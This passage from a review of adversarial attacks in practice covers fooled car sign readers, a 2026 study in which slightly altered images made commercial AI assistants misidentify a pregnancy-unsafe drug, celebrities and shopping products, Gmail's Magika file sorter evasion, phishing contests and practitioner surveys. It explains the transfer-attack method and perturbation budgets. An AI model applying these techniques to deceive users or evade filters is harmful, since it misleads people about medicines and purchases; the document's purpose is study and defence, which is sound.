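The NDSS experiment covered only two types of sign and the software installed in four cars at the time. An update could remove C2's weakness or introduce a new one in C3, and the owner might not notice either change. The later test's result for "children crossing" shows that other signs matter too.

The test speed of 5 mph may also have affected the results. A car at 50 mph covers the same stretch in a tenth of the time, so it has fewer chances to detect a sign. By the simple arithmetic above, going from 20 chances to 2 raises the hiding attack's success rate from 36 to 90 percent and lowers the fake sign's from 88 to 19 percent. Slow tests may therefore understate how dangerous hiding attacks are at normal speeds.

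A more serious gap is that Wang and colleagues tried ready-made attacks rather than tuning them to one car. A determined attacker could buy or rent the car model he wants to fool, test printed patterns on it, and keep whatever works. In a private yard, he could probably make two thousand attempts undisturbed. Other cars of the same model with the same software would then likely share the weakness.

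The tests on the four cars are also weak evidence about driverless vehicles. Operators of these vehicles argue that they are harder to fool because they combine several sensors. After the billboard test, people at companies including the robotaxi firm Cruise pointed to lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so a flashed picture does not affect it. But a driverless vehicle has nobody at the wheel to step in when the system makes a mistake.

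The best-known test on a robotaxi was informal. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records that Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got driverless Waymo cars to stop by standing near the road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. According to CarExpert, the car moved off again when he walked away or covered the shirt. Some viewers objected that it had only stopped for a pedestrian, so he tried again from the footpath. The OECD entry lists no injury. The shirt required no computation to design, and stopping unnecessarily for a man near the kerb is safer than failing to stop when needed.

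### Crashes, traffic cones and missing signs

Nobody appears to have traced a crash to a road sign altered or faked to fool a car's model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an attacker can peel off a sticker, and an image flashed on a billboard leaves almost no trace. The driver is also an obvious suspect when a car with driver assistance runs a stop sign.

Cruder interference with driverless cars does have victims. Cuthbertson reports in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that a man in Denver allegedly blocked Waymo cars with his own, surrounded them with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Waymo attributes at least 30 incidents to him and says cleaning costs $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. Prosecutors declined to charge him, calling it a civil matter. The cones stop the cars because the software treats them as construction that the car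 is not allowed to pass. The car identifies the cones correctly, so better vision would not help.

Knocking over a stop sign is an even simpler attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that this takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and fools the model every time. The paper adds that designers must prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs down.

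People have died at junctions with missing signs. The National Registry of Exonerations describes a crash in Hillsborough County, Florida, in February 1996, when a truck hit a car and killed three 18-year-olds who had driven into a junction without stopping. The stop sign was lying beside the road. A jury convicted three young people of manslaughter for taking it down, and a judge sentenced each to 15 years. They admitted stealing other signs but denied touching that one. Several witnesses later said it had been down for days, and another had seen a truck backing towards it the day before the crash, so it is uncertain how the sign came down. An appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions in 2001 because of improper remarks by the prosecution, and prosecutors then dropped those charges.

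Sign theft was not unusual. A defence lawyer told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that when the court asked potential jurors whether they had ever taken a sign, half raised a hand, and three of those ended up on the six-member jury. Someone who takes a sign as a souvenir fits the definition of reckless use, although they are not attacking an AI system.

The comparison with vandalism is convincing for hidden signs, because someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction has little reason to learn machine learning. It is less convincing for fake signs. A false 5 km/h limit disguised as an advertisement would mean nothing to most human drivers, so nobody would report it. Ma and colleagues warn that a car that obeyed it on a motorway could brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision.

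## Altered images tested on commercial AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT can make a wider range of mistakes than a car's sign reader because they answer almost any question about almost any picture. People rely on the answers when they decide what to believe, buy or eat. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested how an attacker could exploit that trust. The team, mainly known for security research at ETH Zurich, slightly altered pictures and showed them to models from six companies: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.2, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Grok also answers users' questions in public on the social network X.

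They call the result "authority laundering". When a trusted assistant states a false claim that few people would accept from a stranger, the claim looks like an objective judgment.

### How one picture passes for another

An image-reading assistant uses an encoder to turn the picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a language model to write an answer based on the embedding and the user's question. Encoders give similar embeddings to pictures with similar content, so two photographs of oyster mushrooms end up close together and a photograph of a bus ends up far from both. CLIP, a widely used family of public encoders, also embeds text, and it places the words "oyster mushroom" near the mushroom photographs.

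The attacker starts with a source picture x, which people will see, and picks a target t, a picture or phrase that the model should perceive instead. He then looks for an altered picture x′ whose embedding is as close as possible to the target's in several public encoders at once:

maximise sim(E₁(x′), E₁(t)) + … + sim(Eₖ(x′), Eₖ(t))

while |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for every i

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. As with the linear score in the first section, many small changes to the image add up to a large change in the embedding. Most of the experiments used a budget e of 8/255.

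This is a transfer attack, since the attacker has no access to the internals of ChatGPT or Grok. Using several encoders helps because a change that exploits a quirk of one does little to the others. The changes that work on all of them seem to contain recognisable traces of the target. When Zhang and colleagues started from a random image and moved it towards the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words became visible, and Grok turned the result into a realistic picture of Musk with a cigarette. Traces that every encoder represents in a similar way would explain why the attack also works on commercial products. Altered images meant to make a model break its rules transfer much less readily, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes little or no transfer of such image jailbreaks between models.

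### An honest answer about the wrong picture

Developers train assistants to be truthful and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak has to defeat that training, but this attack doesn't. If an altered image makes a model perceive a box of vitamins and the model calls it safe, it has answered correctly about what it perceives. Training in good behaviour changes how a model responds to a danger it recognises, and this attack prevents the model from recognising the danger. An assistant's reputation for good behaviour even helps the attacker, because users are more likely to believe its wrong answers.

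The model's honesty also limits what the attack can achieve. Zhang and colleagues plan each attack by imagining someone who can show the model any picture while people see a different one. Even this attacker could not get an assistant with access to the news to announce that a living celebrity had died, because no picture makes that an honest answer. He would have to mislead people through the context. In the paper's example, readers see a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, while Grok perceives a portrait of Musk. The attacker asks only who this is, Grok names Musk, and readers wrongly conclude that Musk has died, though Grok never said so. The trick fails if someone else words the question more precisely.

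### Historical photographs, famous faces and a medicine box

To test whether the models would make false claims about history, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and altered each towards the phrase "fake news". They asked every model about each picture five times, for 40 answers per model. For a second test, they took pictures of ten celebrities, altered each picture towards each of the other nine celebrities, and asked who the person was.

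| Model | Called a real event fake | Gave the chosen false name | Missed the true person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 Pro Image for events, 3.1 Pro for faces) | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |

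For seven of the eight photographs, every model called the event fake at least once in five tries.

The first column is hard to interpret because "fake" is a partly correct answer. The researchers had altered the pictures, and one of ChatGPT's published replies is that the image appears altered or synthetic. When the researchers showed several models an original next to its altered version and asked which one was manipulated, all of them chose correctly. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore come from the visible noise rather than the phrase "fake news". Photographs altered towards a harmless phrase would separate the two explanations, but the published results for this test don't include any. Either way, someone who wants to know whether the moon landing happened gets a misleading answer.

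The celebrity test is better evidence that an attacker can control the answer, since noise alone would not make a model name one particular singer. It also shows that hiding a face is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one, which is the attack that can damage somebody's reputation by producing a false name. The attack worked better on pairs of the same gender than on mixed pairs, though ten people are too few to say who is most at risk.

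GPT's and Claude's refusals to identify people did not reliably protect against the attack. The researchers altered a screenshot of a news report about a drug-dealing arrest so that models would see Musk, who had nothing to do with the arrest. Grok and Qwen named him in all five attempts, while GPT and Claude refused to name anyone. But with a report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, GPT and Claude named Musk every time, even though the actor's name was in the text, and only Llama answered correctly.

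In the most alarming result, the researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini recognised the drug and gave a warning. The test used one picture and one target, so the five-of-six rate cannot be generalised to other medicines. The attacker also has to supply the picture, so a woman who photographs her own medicine box is not exposed to this attack.

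That condition is easier to meet on social media. In another demonstration, one user posts an altered picture of death cap mushrooms and recommends them for soup. A second user asks Grok whether that is a good idea, and Grok mistakes them for oyster mushrooms and agrees. *Asking Grok* (2026) points out that other users in the conversation can see Grok's answers, so a single altered picture could mislead people who never asked anything. Posting such a picture as a joke would be a clear example of reckless use.

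Zhang and colleagues also got altered images past several commercial content filters.

### Shopping advice

Sellers choose their own product photographs and profit from every extra sale, so they have a more obvious motive than most attackers in these experiments. The researchers showed the models a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and all of them recommended the G-Shock. After the researchers altered the picture of the $50 watch towards a $10,000 Rolex, all the models recommended the $50 watch instead. The researchers then put a picture of a candy watch, altered towards an Apple Watch, into a screenshot of Amazon search results. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than the competing products.

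Making a rival's product look worse took an even smaller change, with a budget of only 4/255. The celebrity attack almost never produced the chosen name at that budget. All six models preferred a $400 Apple Watch to a $280 Samsung watch until the researchers altered the Apple Watch's image to make the models see it as more like a toy. Most of the models then switched, according to the paper's text, though a caption reports that all did. This attack probably needed less change because the Apple Watch only had to lose some of its appeal, whereas the celebrity attack had to make the model settle on one person out of thousands. A real seller would still find such sabotage difficult because sellers cannot usually edit a competitor's listing.

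Other researchers have steered shopping agents with altered pictures. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) altered product photographs in a test shop that displayed five at a time, and *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) altered the small preview images on a page. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) set up 200 choices between an expensive and a cheap item, based on Amazon, eBay and the Chinese site Taobao. With unaltered pictures, one agent chose the expensive item 4 percent of the time. A plain sales banner pasted onto the picture raised this to 32 percent. Anyone can make a banner, but the marketplace's staff can see it, which is presumably why a dishonest seller would use the subtler method.

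### Hand-picked pictures, visible traces and printed words

Zhang and colleagues chose their pictures and targets by hand, and they say they wanted to show a range of outcomes, not just successes. The tests with 40 answers or 90 pairings do not depend on one lucky picture, but the single demonstrations with mushrooms and watches might.

An attacker would also choose by hand, trying several variants on a private account and posting only one that works. If each variant had a 22 percent chance, the lowest rate in the celebrity test, at least one of ten would succeed 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰). This assumes that the variants succeed or fail independently, which may overstate the attacker's chances, since some faces or products may resist every variant. Because an attacker can choose among variants, the researchers call their success rates strict lower bounds. That is fair when the attacker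 controls both the picture and the question, but less so when a stranger asks the question in his own words.

Even at 4/255 or 8/255, the changes can leave faint shapes that an attentive person may notice in a large picture. Those shapes may also be why the attack transfers so well, so an attacker who wants a subtler picture may have to accept a lower chance of success. But *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which participants judged only 30 to 32 percent of altered images to be altered, at a budget of 16/255. Someone scrolling through a feed would probably notice even fewer.

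Printed words are a bigger obstacle, because the models read text well. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a news screenshot, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but failed again when the question directed the model to the article's text. The attack on the medicine box required a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

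Long answers can also reveal the attack to an attentive reader. In one demonstration, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and praised their Air Jordan styling. In another, Grok warned that Tylenol, a common painkiller, was unsafe in pregnancy, then discussed Roaccutane by name. When asked for a one-sentence answer, Grok gave only the false warning, without the explanation.

### Newer models and stronger attacks

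Nobody appears to have repeated the medicine or history tests on newer models, but other groups have run a simpler test on them. They alter a picture towards a target picture, ask the model to describe the altered picture and the target, and have a second model score how similar the descriptions are. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counts as a success. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives an example of a success in which a model describes a military tank as an ambulance.

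Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested five new commercial models in August 2026. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tested three even newer models in November. Both groups used 1,000 pairs of pictures per test and a budget of 16/255, twice the budget Zhang's group mostly used.

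| Test | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 56–61% (three versions of GPT-5.6) | 76% (Opus 5) | 81% (3.7 Flash) |
| Shahgir and colleagues, first photo collection | 37% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 72% (Opus 5.5) | 51% (4 Argon) |
| Shahgir and colleagues, second photo collection | 17% | 50% | 36% |

The two groups used different attacks, photographs and scoring models, so the fall from the first row to the second does not show that the companies made progress. The third row shows how much the photographs alone affect the results. The perturbation budget matters at least as much. At 8/255, Shahgir and colleagues succeeded only 22 to 25 percent of the time on open models. Claude did worst or nearly worst in these tests, although it did best with the historical photographs, so a model's result on one task is weak evidence of its safety on another.

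There is better evidence that newer models resist older attacks. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90 percent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Jia and colleagues ran the same method on six commercial models from 2026, it succeeded between 22 and 54 percent of the time. Their own newer attack averaged 75 percent on the same six models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93 percent against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the target beforehand, and up to 97 percent with queries.

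*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of 50 papers by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), concludes that attacks built with diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators, still lag behind other methods against leading closed models. One such attack had an average success rate of only 16 percent in the comparison by Jia and colleagues.

Attacks also need less computation than they used to. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network to produce altered pictures directly. It used about a hundredth of the computation of an established method and succeeded slightly more often on open models. This trend lowers C in the cost model from the second section, though C was probably never the main obstacle here.

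### Cleaning the picture and thinking longer

Jia and colleagues tested six defences that clean a picture before it reaches the model, including JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time on average. JPEG compression cut this to 80.3 percent, and the most effective defence cut it to 58.7 percent. The average success rate across all six was 68.8 percent.

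Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, had more success with a purifier that adds noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and much of the attacker's pattern. Their shopping agent, built on an open model, had to find a requested product among five, one of which carried a plainly visible alteration. It chose correctly on 87.5 percent of attacked pages with the purifier and 40 percent with JPEG compression. Both defenses reduced accuracy on unattacked pages by the same amount.

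Those figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Against one who did, the purifier's figure fell to 57.5 percent and JPEG's to 8.3. A stronger version of the purifier scored 80.8 percent against an informed attacker, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by about 5 percentage points instead of 3. Both results come from only 60 pages, and a better attack might lower them further. Zhang and colleagues note that thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 all failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

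OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that its o1 model did better on altered images when it had more time to reason. However, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that o1 was still far less accurate on altered images than on clean ones. It also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet using descriptions from a vision model that the altered images had already fooled. Extra reasoning did not help at all, as one would expect when the reasoning starts from a wrong description. A vision model trained on adversarial examples supplied better descriptions, and Claude then beat o1 with very little reasoning.

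Reverse image search may not help either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Google's tool returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

Some protection may come from outside the model. An assistant that always names the product or drug it identifies gives the user a chance to catch an error, and this takes almost no extra effort. Cameras could also attach a cryptographic signature to each picture, which would reveal later changes, but that requires new hardware and does not help with the billions of unsigned pictures already online.

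### From curiosity to practical threat

Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples, after a decade as an academic curiosity, have become a practical danger. An AI assistant's user sees the same image as the model, they argue, so an attacker has to alter it without the user noticing. This is their answer to sceptics who said that cruder methods, such as knocking over a stop sign, work just as well, since a user would notice a crude change.

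The technical half of this claim is well supported. The researchers used basic methods that were about ten years old, and others have since fooled newer models with better ones. The practical half depends on whether anyone has a reason to prefer this attack to an easier one. A person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can write a fake Grok answer and post a screenshot of it, which takes no calculation. The altered picture's one real advantage over the screenshot is that a doubtful reader who asks Grok the same question may get the same false answer.

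People sent about 1.56 million fact-checking requests in English to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, according to a count cited in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). In the paper's own sample from early 2026, only 5 percent of the answered requests to Grok asked whether a picture or video was authentic, and 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link that a reader could check. Only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts displayed a note from X's volunteer fact-checkers, so few other corrections were available. But the paper also cites research showing that Grok's answers often reach small audiences, which limits the damage any one answer can do.

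So far, researchers have demonstrated these harms only in tests. Zhang and colleagues say only that real attacks may start to appear. They notified xAI in February 2026 and got no reply. A victim would have trouble recognising an attack, because a normal-looking picture with a wrong answer beneath it resembles an ordinary AI mistake. Grok may already make many of those mistakes. Wack and Warren found that, on 188 posts rated by professional fact-checkers, an earlier version agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3 percent of the time.

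Shopping is the most plausible place for real attacks to begin. It is also the easiest place to look for them, because an altered product photograph stays on the listing for as long as the seller hopes to profit from it. A marketplace could run its photographs through a public encoder and flag mismatches, such as a photograph of a candy watch that the encoder matches to an Apple Watch.

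## Spam, phishing and malware filters: tests, company logs and surveys

Criminals attack spam, phishing and malware filters all the time, whereas altered pictures have so far fooled AI assistants only in tests. Cisco reports blocking 9 million malicious emails an hour, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Many of these filters use machine learning, so they are a good place to check whether real attackers use the methods that researchers study. Researchers have attacked working filters, read a security company's logs, and asked people who build AI systems what attacks they have seen. Their findings differ, partly because each method misses different attacks.

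### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Gmail checks attachments in stages, because running every advanced scanner on every file would take too much computing power. A quick check looks for known malware. A sorting step then identifies the file type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. Magika, a small neural network that Google also publishes for anyone to use, is one of the tools that do this sorting. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file can go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs, and the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

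Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind tested how easily someone could cause that mistake. Gmail was then running the same version of Magika that Google had published, so they could work as white-box attackers and calculate which bytes to change. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, from the beginning, middle and end. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes made Magika misidentify about 90 percent of them. Some of those changes would have broken the file, so the researchers repeated the attack on seven common formats, changing only parts that a program ignores, such as comments. They succeeded 90 percent of the time with 13 bytes and every time with more.

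Those percentages measure how often Magika was wrong, not how often malware reached an inbox. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes testing the whole route with a single malicious PDF, which the researchers sent through Gmail to another account of their own. The attack worked, but how often it would work is unknown. The researchers picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, so that the first check would not stop it. They also had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail appears to send files with that ending to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The renamed file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other computers an attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the ending back.

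The researchers then tried the obvious fixes, which worked poorly. Google could train a fresh copy of the model for production and keep it secret, but attacks that changed 10 bytes and were built on one copy still fooled another 35 percent of the time, and an attacker who trained several copies succeeded much more often. Training the model on altered files lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99 percent to 97 percent when the training covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90 percent when it covered 15.

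The chosen fix scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, so an attacker without the key cannot practise on an accurate copy of the model. Even an attacker who trained hundreds of models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file, and Google has built it into Gmail. The scrambling does not stop someone who obtains the key or can send Gmail a very large number of test files.

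The researchers concede that having to change 50 bytes is not much of an obstacle. Nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment, so a criminal could change 1,000 of them as easily as 13. The number of bytes changed is useful for comparing defences, but it is a poor measure of how much work a criminal would have to do.

### Four perfect scores in a phishing contest

Contests measure that work slightly better, because people compete for weeks and leave a record. In August and September 2021, security companies ran a contest that gave contestants ten phishing pages, which are fake web pages designed to steal passwords. Contestants had to change each page's code so that the page looked the same to visitors but got past seven machine-learning detectors. After each query, a detector returned its estimate of the probability that the page was phishing, and an estimate below 0.1 counted as a success.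 Ties went to the team with fewer queries. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' records.

Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. A team that succeeded on every first attempt would have used 70 queries, one for each page on each detector.

| Place | Queries | Queries per combination | Last submission | What is known of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 4.6 | Day 42 | Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, using expert changes to the code |
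| 2nd | 343 | 4.9 | Day 41 | Expert changes to the code |
| 3rd | 608 | 8.7 | Day 12 | One person, using expert changes to the code |
| 4th | 9,982 | 143 | By day 42 | Probably an automated search |

Research papers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries it uses. The winners used the fewest queries, and the fourth team used 31 times as many. The ranking could easily be reversed if it were based on human work. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The two winners finished on the last day, so they may have spent as much as 84 person-days, though nobody recorded anyone's hours. The fourth team probably automated most of its work.

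The scoreboard is also a large part of why the top teams used so few queries. From day 12 it publicly showed a leading count of 608 queries. The second-placed team finished on day 41 with 343, and seven hours later the winners submitted nine pages that beat every detector. The winners said they had first considered copying the detectors by querying them heavily, much as researchers did with Proofpoint's email filter, but gave up the idea when they saw the leader's 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account, because the score of 608 had been public for a month. Still, contestants clearly limited their queries because the number of queries decided the ranking.

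A criminal has no such reason. If a query cost one cent, the fourth team would have spent about $100, which is less than a security specialist earns in a day. In the cost model from the second section, nearly all of C here is wages, so a criminal would use ten thousand queries to save a week of expert work.

A defender who monitors queries can easily notice ten thousand attempts from one account but may miss 320 spread over six weeks. The number of queries is therefore a reasonable measure of how visible an attack is, which is different from how much work it takes.

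A 2020 malware contest in the same series had a separate round for defenders. The winning detector combined a list of known malware, a trained model and a check for people testing it with repeated queries. It stopped 77 percent of the malicious programs that attackers submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of theirs past every detector, including this one. They hid each malicious program inside another program, a well-known trick that needs no calculation.

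### A month of uncertain phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples made by real criminals, since contestants have to follow rules. They asked a leading security company for the logs of its commercial phishing detector, a group of image models that examine screenshots of web pages. One model identifies the logo, for example, and another looks for login forms. If the detector can't classify a page confidently, it sends the page to a human analyst.

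In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. The researchers considered only pages that imitated the 40 most common targets. Two of them looked through these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped after finding 100 candidates in about 4,600 pages. Most of the other pages they checked were hard to classify for reasons other than deliberate evasion, such as a new company logo that was missing from the training data.

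The 100 candidates used simple tricks. Twenty-five showed the company's name in a different style, 23 blurred the logo, and 20 cut off part of it. Others stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it or misspelled words such as "password". Sixteen left out the company's name and 13 left out the logo, including six that omitted both. These tricks stop software from reading the text in a picture, and phishers have used similar ones for decades. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients, which white-box attackers calculate to work out which way to change each input.

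The candidates made up about 2 percent of the pages inspected, which suggests roughly 200 in the whole month. The sample included only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. Analysts never saw pages that it confidently classified as safe, so these figures do not estimate how often criminals fool the detector.

This gap matters most for the gradient attacks that the researchers were looking for, because these push the detector's score as far as possible towards "safe". In the 2021 contest a page succeeded only if its score fell below 0.1, and a commercial detector would probably have let such a page through without human review. The blurred logos were in the sample because they had only partly fooled the detector. A sample of uncertain pages is therefore likely to miss the most successful gradient attacks.

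The sample is also small. If 3 percent of such pages came from gradient methods, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Nobody can reliably tell from a screenshot how a page was made, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that only the attacker could settle the question. Researchers could also mistake carelessness for an attempt at evasion. A blurred logo may come from a criminal who copied a small picture and wasn't trying to fool any software.

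What the logs do establish is that criminals' simple tricks confuse a commercial detector, at least enough for a person to have to look.

### Why a blocked spammer learns so little

A contestant in 2021 got an exact probability from each detector after every attempt, but a spammer on Facebook gets much less information. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a further step behind the four layers of defence from the first section (automation, account, activity and content), in which Facebook decides how to respond to a suspicious action. It may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. Two identical posts can get different responses for reasons unrelated to the posts.

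The layers also share information. If an account looks slightly suspicious but not bad enough to block, Facebook may lower the number of posts it can make per hour. The spammer then hits a posting limit because of his account, but may spend days rewording a message that had nothing wrong with it. This makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error, because the attacker often can't tell which change helped.

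This design relies on spammers having to post in bulk, which looks different from normal use. They have to because each post earns very little, since few people buy products like fake sunglasses. A patient spammer who imitates an ordinary user may well get past the activity layer, but Facebook can accept that because few spammers will go to so much trouble for so little money.

The argument is weaker for people who aren't after money. Someone who wants to spread one cruel picture, or who posts something dangerous as a joke, needs to succeed only once and can use a real account at normal speed. The first three layers then have little to detect, so the content classifier is almost the only obstacle.

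Companies that sell malware filters make a similar economic argument. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued on Twitter in July 2022 that calculating an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different malicious files that share no feature a company could recognise them by. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, answered that his group had never claimed to beat a complete antivirus product and only wanted to show that some designs were weak.

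Both men can be right, because Berlin was describing attacks on thousands of customers, and a spy who sends one file to one embassy doesn't need many different files. Berlin's argument also depends on skilled programming being expensive, which is less true than in 2022.

Researchers studying network intrusion detectors, which monitor a company's traffic for signs of a break-in, have reached a similar conclusion more recently. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out that an outsider normally cannot see such a detector's output. In their experiments, regularly retraining a detector on recent traffic also made attacks less effective, even when the training data contained no adversarial examples. They also write in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*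 (2026) that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it rests on evidence from 2022.

### What practitioners say they have seen

Logs show one company's experience. Surveys cover many companies, but they depend on what people noticed and are willing to report.

An early survey, by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, covered 28 companies. According to Apruzzese and colleagues' summary, most participants did not know how to respond to an attack on a model, and poisoning worried them most. Their worry is not evidence of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that the survey is one reason why more papers on poisoning appeared in 2021.

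Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Why do so?*, asked about actual events. They put an anonymous questionnaire to 139 people who work with machine learning, mostly in Europe and the United States, and asked whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four people, or 17.3 percent, said yes. That figure is easy to misquote as the share of companies that have suffered an adversarial attack. The participants' own descriptions show why it isn't:

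| What the 24 participants described | Number | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breaches | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other security attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Only five participants, or 3.6 percent, described an attack on a model, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two of the three reports of evasion concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third concerned job seekers who sent spam to improve their chances. One of the two reports of poisoning was vague. In the other, workers hired to label training data feared that the model would replace them, and either stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

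Without the two doubtful vehicle cases, the rate falls to 2.2 percent. If every data breach and unclear answer was an attack on a model, it rises to 14.4 percent. Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the sample of 139 were random, five reports would be compatible with a true rate from about 1.5 to 8 percent.

None of the five cases involved a spam, phishing or malware filter. The best example of an attack on one came from a participant's answer to a different question. The participant had watched a crowd of users carry out a black-box attack without any mathematics. They tried out comments to learn which ones triggered the abuse and spam models, then shared what they had learned with others.

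The sample was not random, either. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and through online groups, one of them devoted to a software toolbox for attacking and defending models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same survey, reports that nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their work. These nine probably had no attacks to report, so leaving them out raises the rate. A tenth person, who declined because of confidentiality, may have had an attack to report.

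If people who had seen an attack were twice as likely to take part in the survey, a reported rate of 3.6 percent would mean a true rate of about 1.8 percent. If only one in ten attacked companies noticed the attack, the true rate would be 36 percent. Nobody knows how much more likely such people were to take part, or what share of attacked companies noticed. Unnoticed attacks could distort the rate much more, because a successful evasion leaves the operator with an ordinary-looking message that the filter let through.

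Grosse and colleagues tried to find out how many attacks go unnoticed. In a second survey, carried out between April and July 2023, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50 and varied widely. Most participants seem to have been guessing, and the researchers decided that the answers were unusable.

In the same survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could do with their systems. Only 4.1 percent gave outsiders both the model itself and a way to send it inputs, as a white-box attacker needs. Gmail gave outsiders both while it used the published version of Magika, so the 13-byte result comes from an unusually exposed system.

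Outsiders could send no queries to 36.5 percent of the systems, fewer than 100 to 15.5 percent, and an unlimited number to 15.6 percent. Only 4.8 percent of participants reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the eleven published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared used a number of queries in that range. A limit below 100 is not necessarily safe. The best teams in the phishing contest needed fewer than five queries for each combination of page and detector, though they could see exact scores and what they learned from one page helped them with the next.

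Newer surveys add very little. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with security training were more concerned about attacks than those without it, while machine learning training made no clear difference. Both findings are uncertain because the sample was so small. The best survey figures therefore come from 2022 and 2023, before many companies gave language models access to their email and files.

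### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

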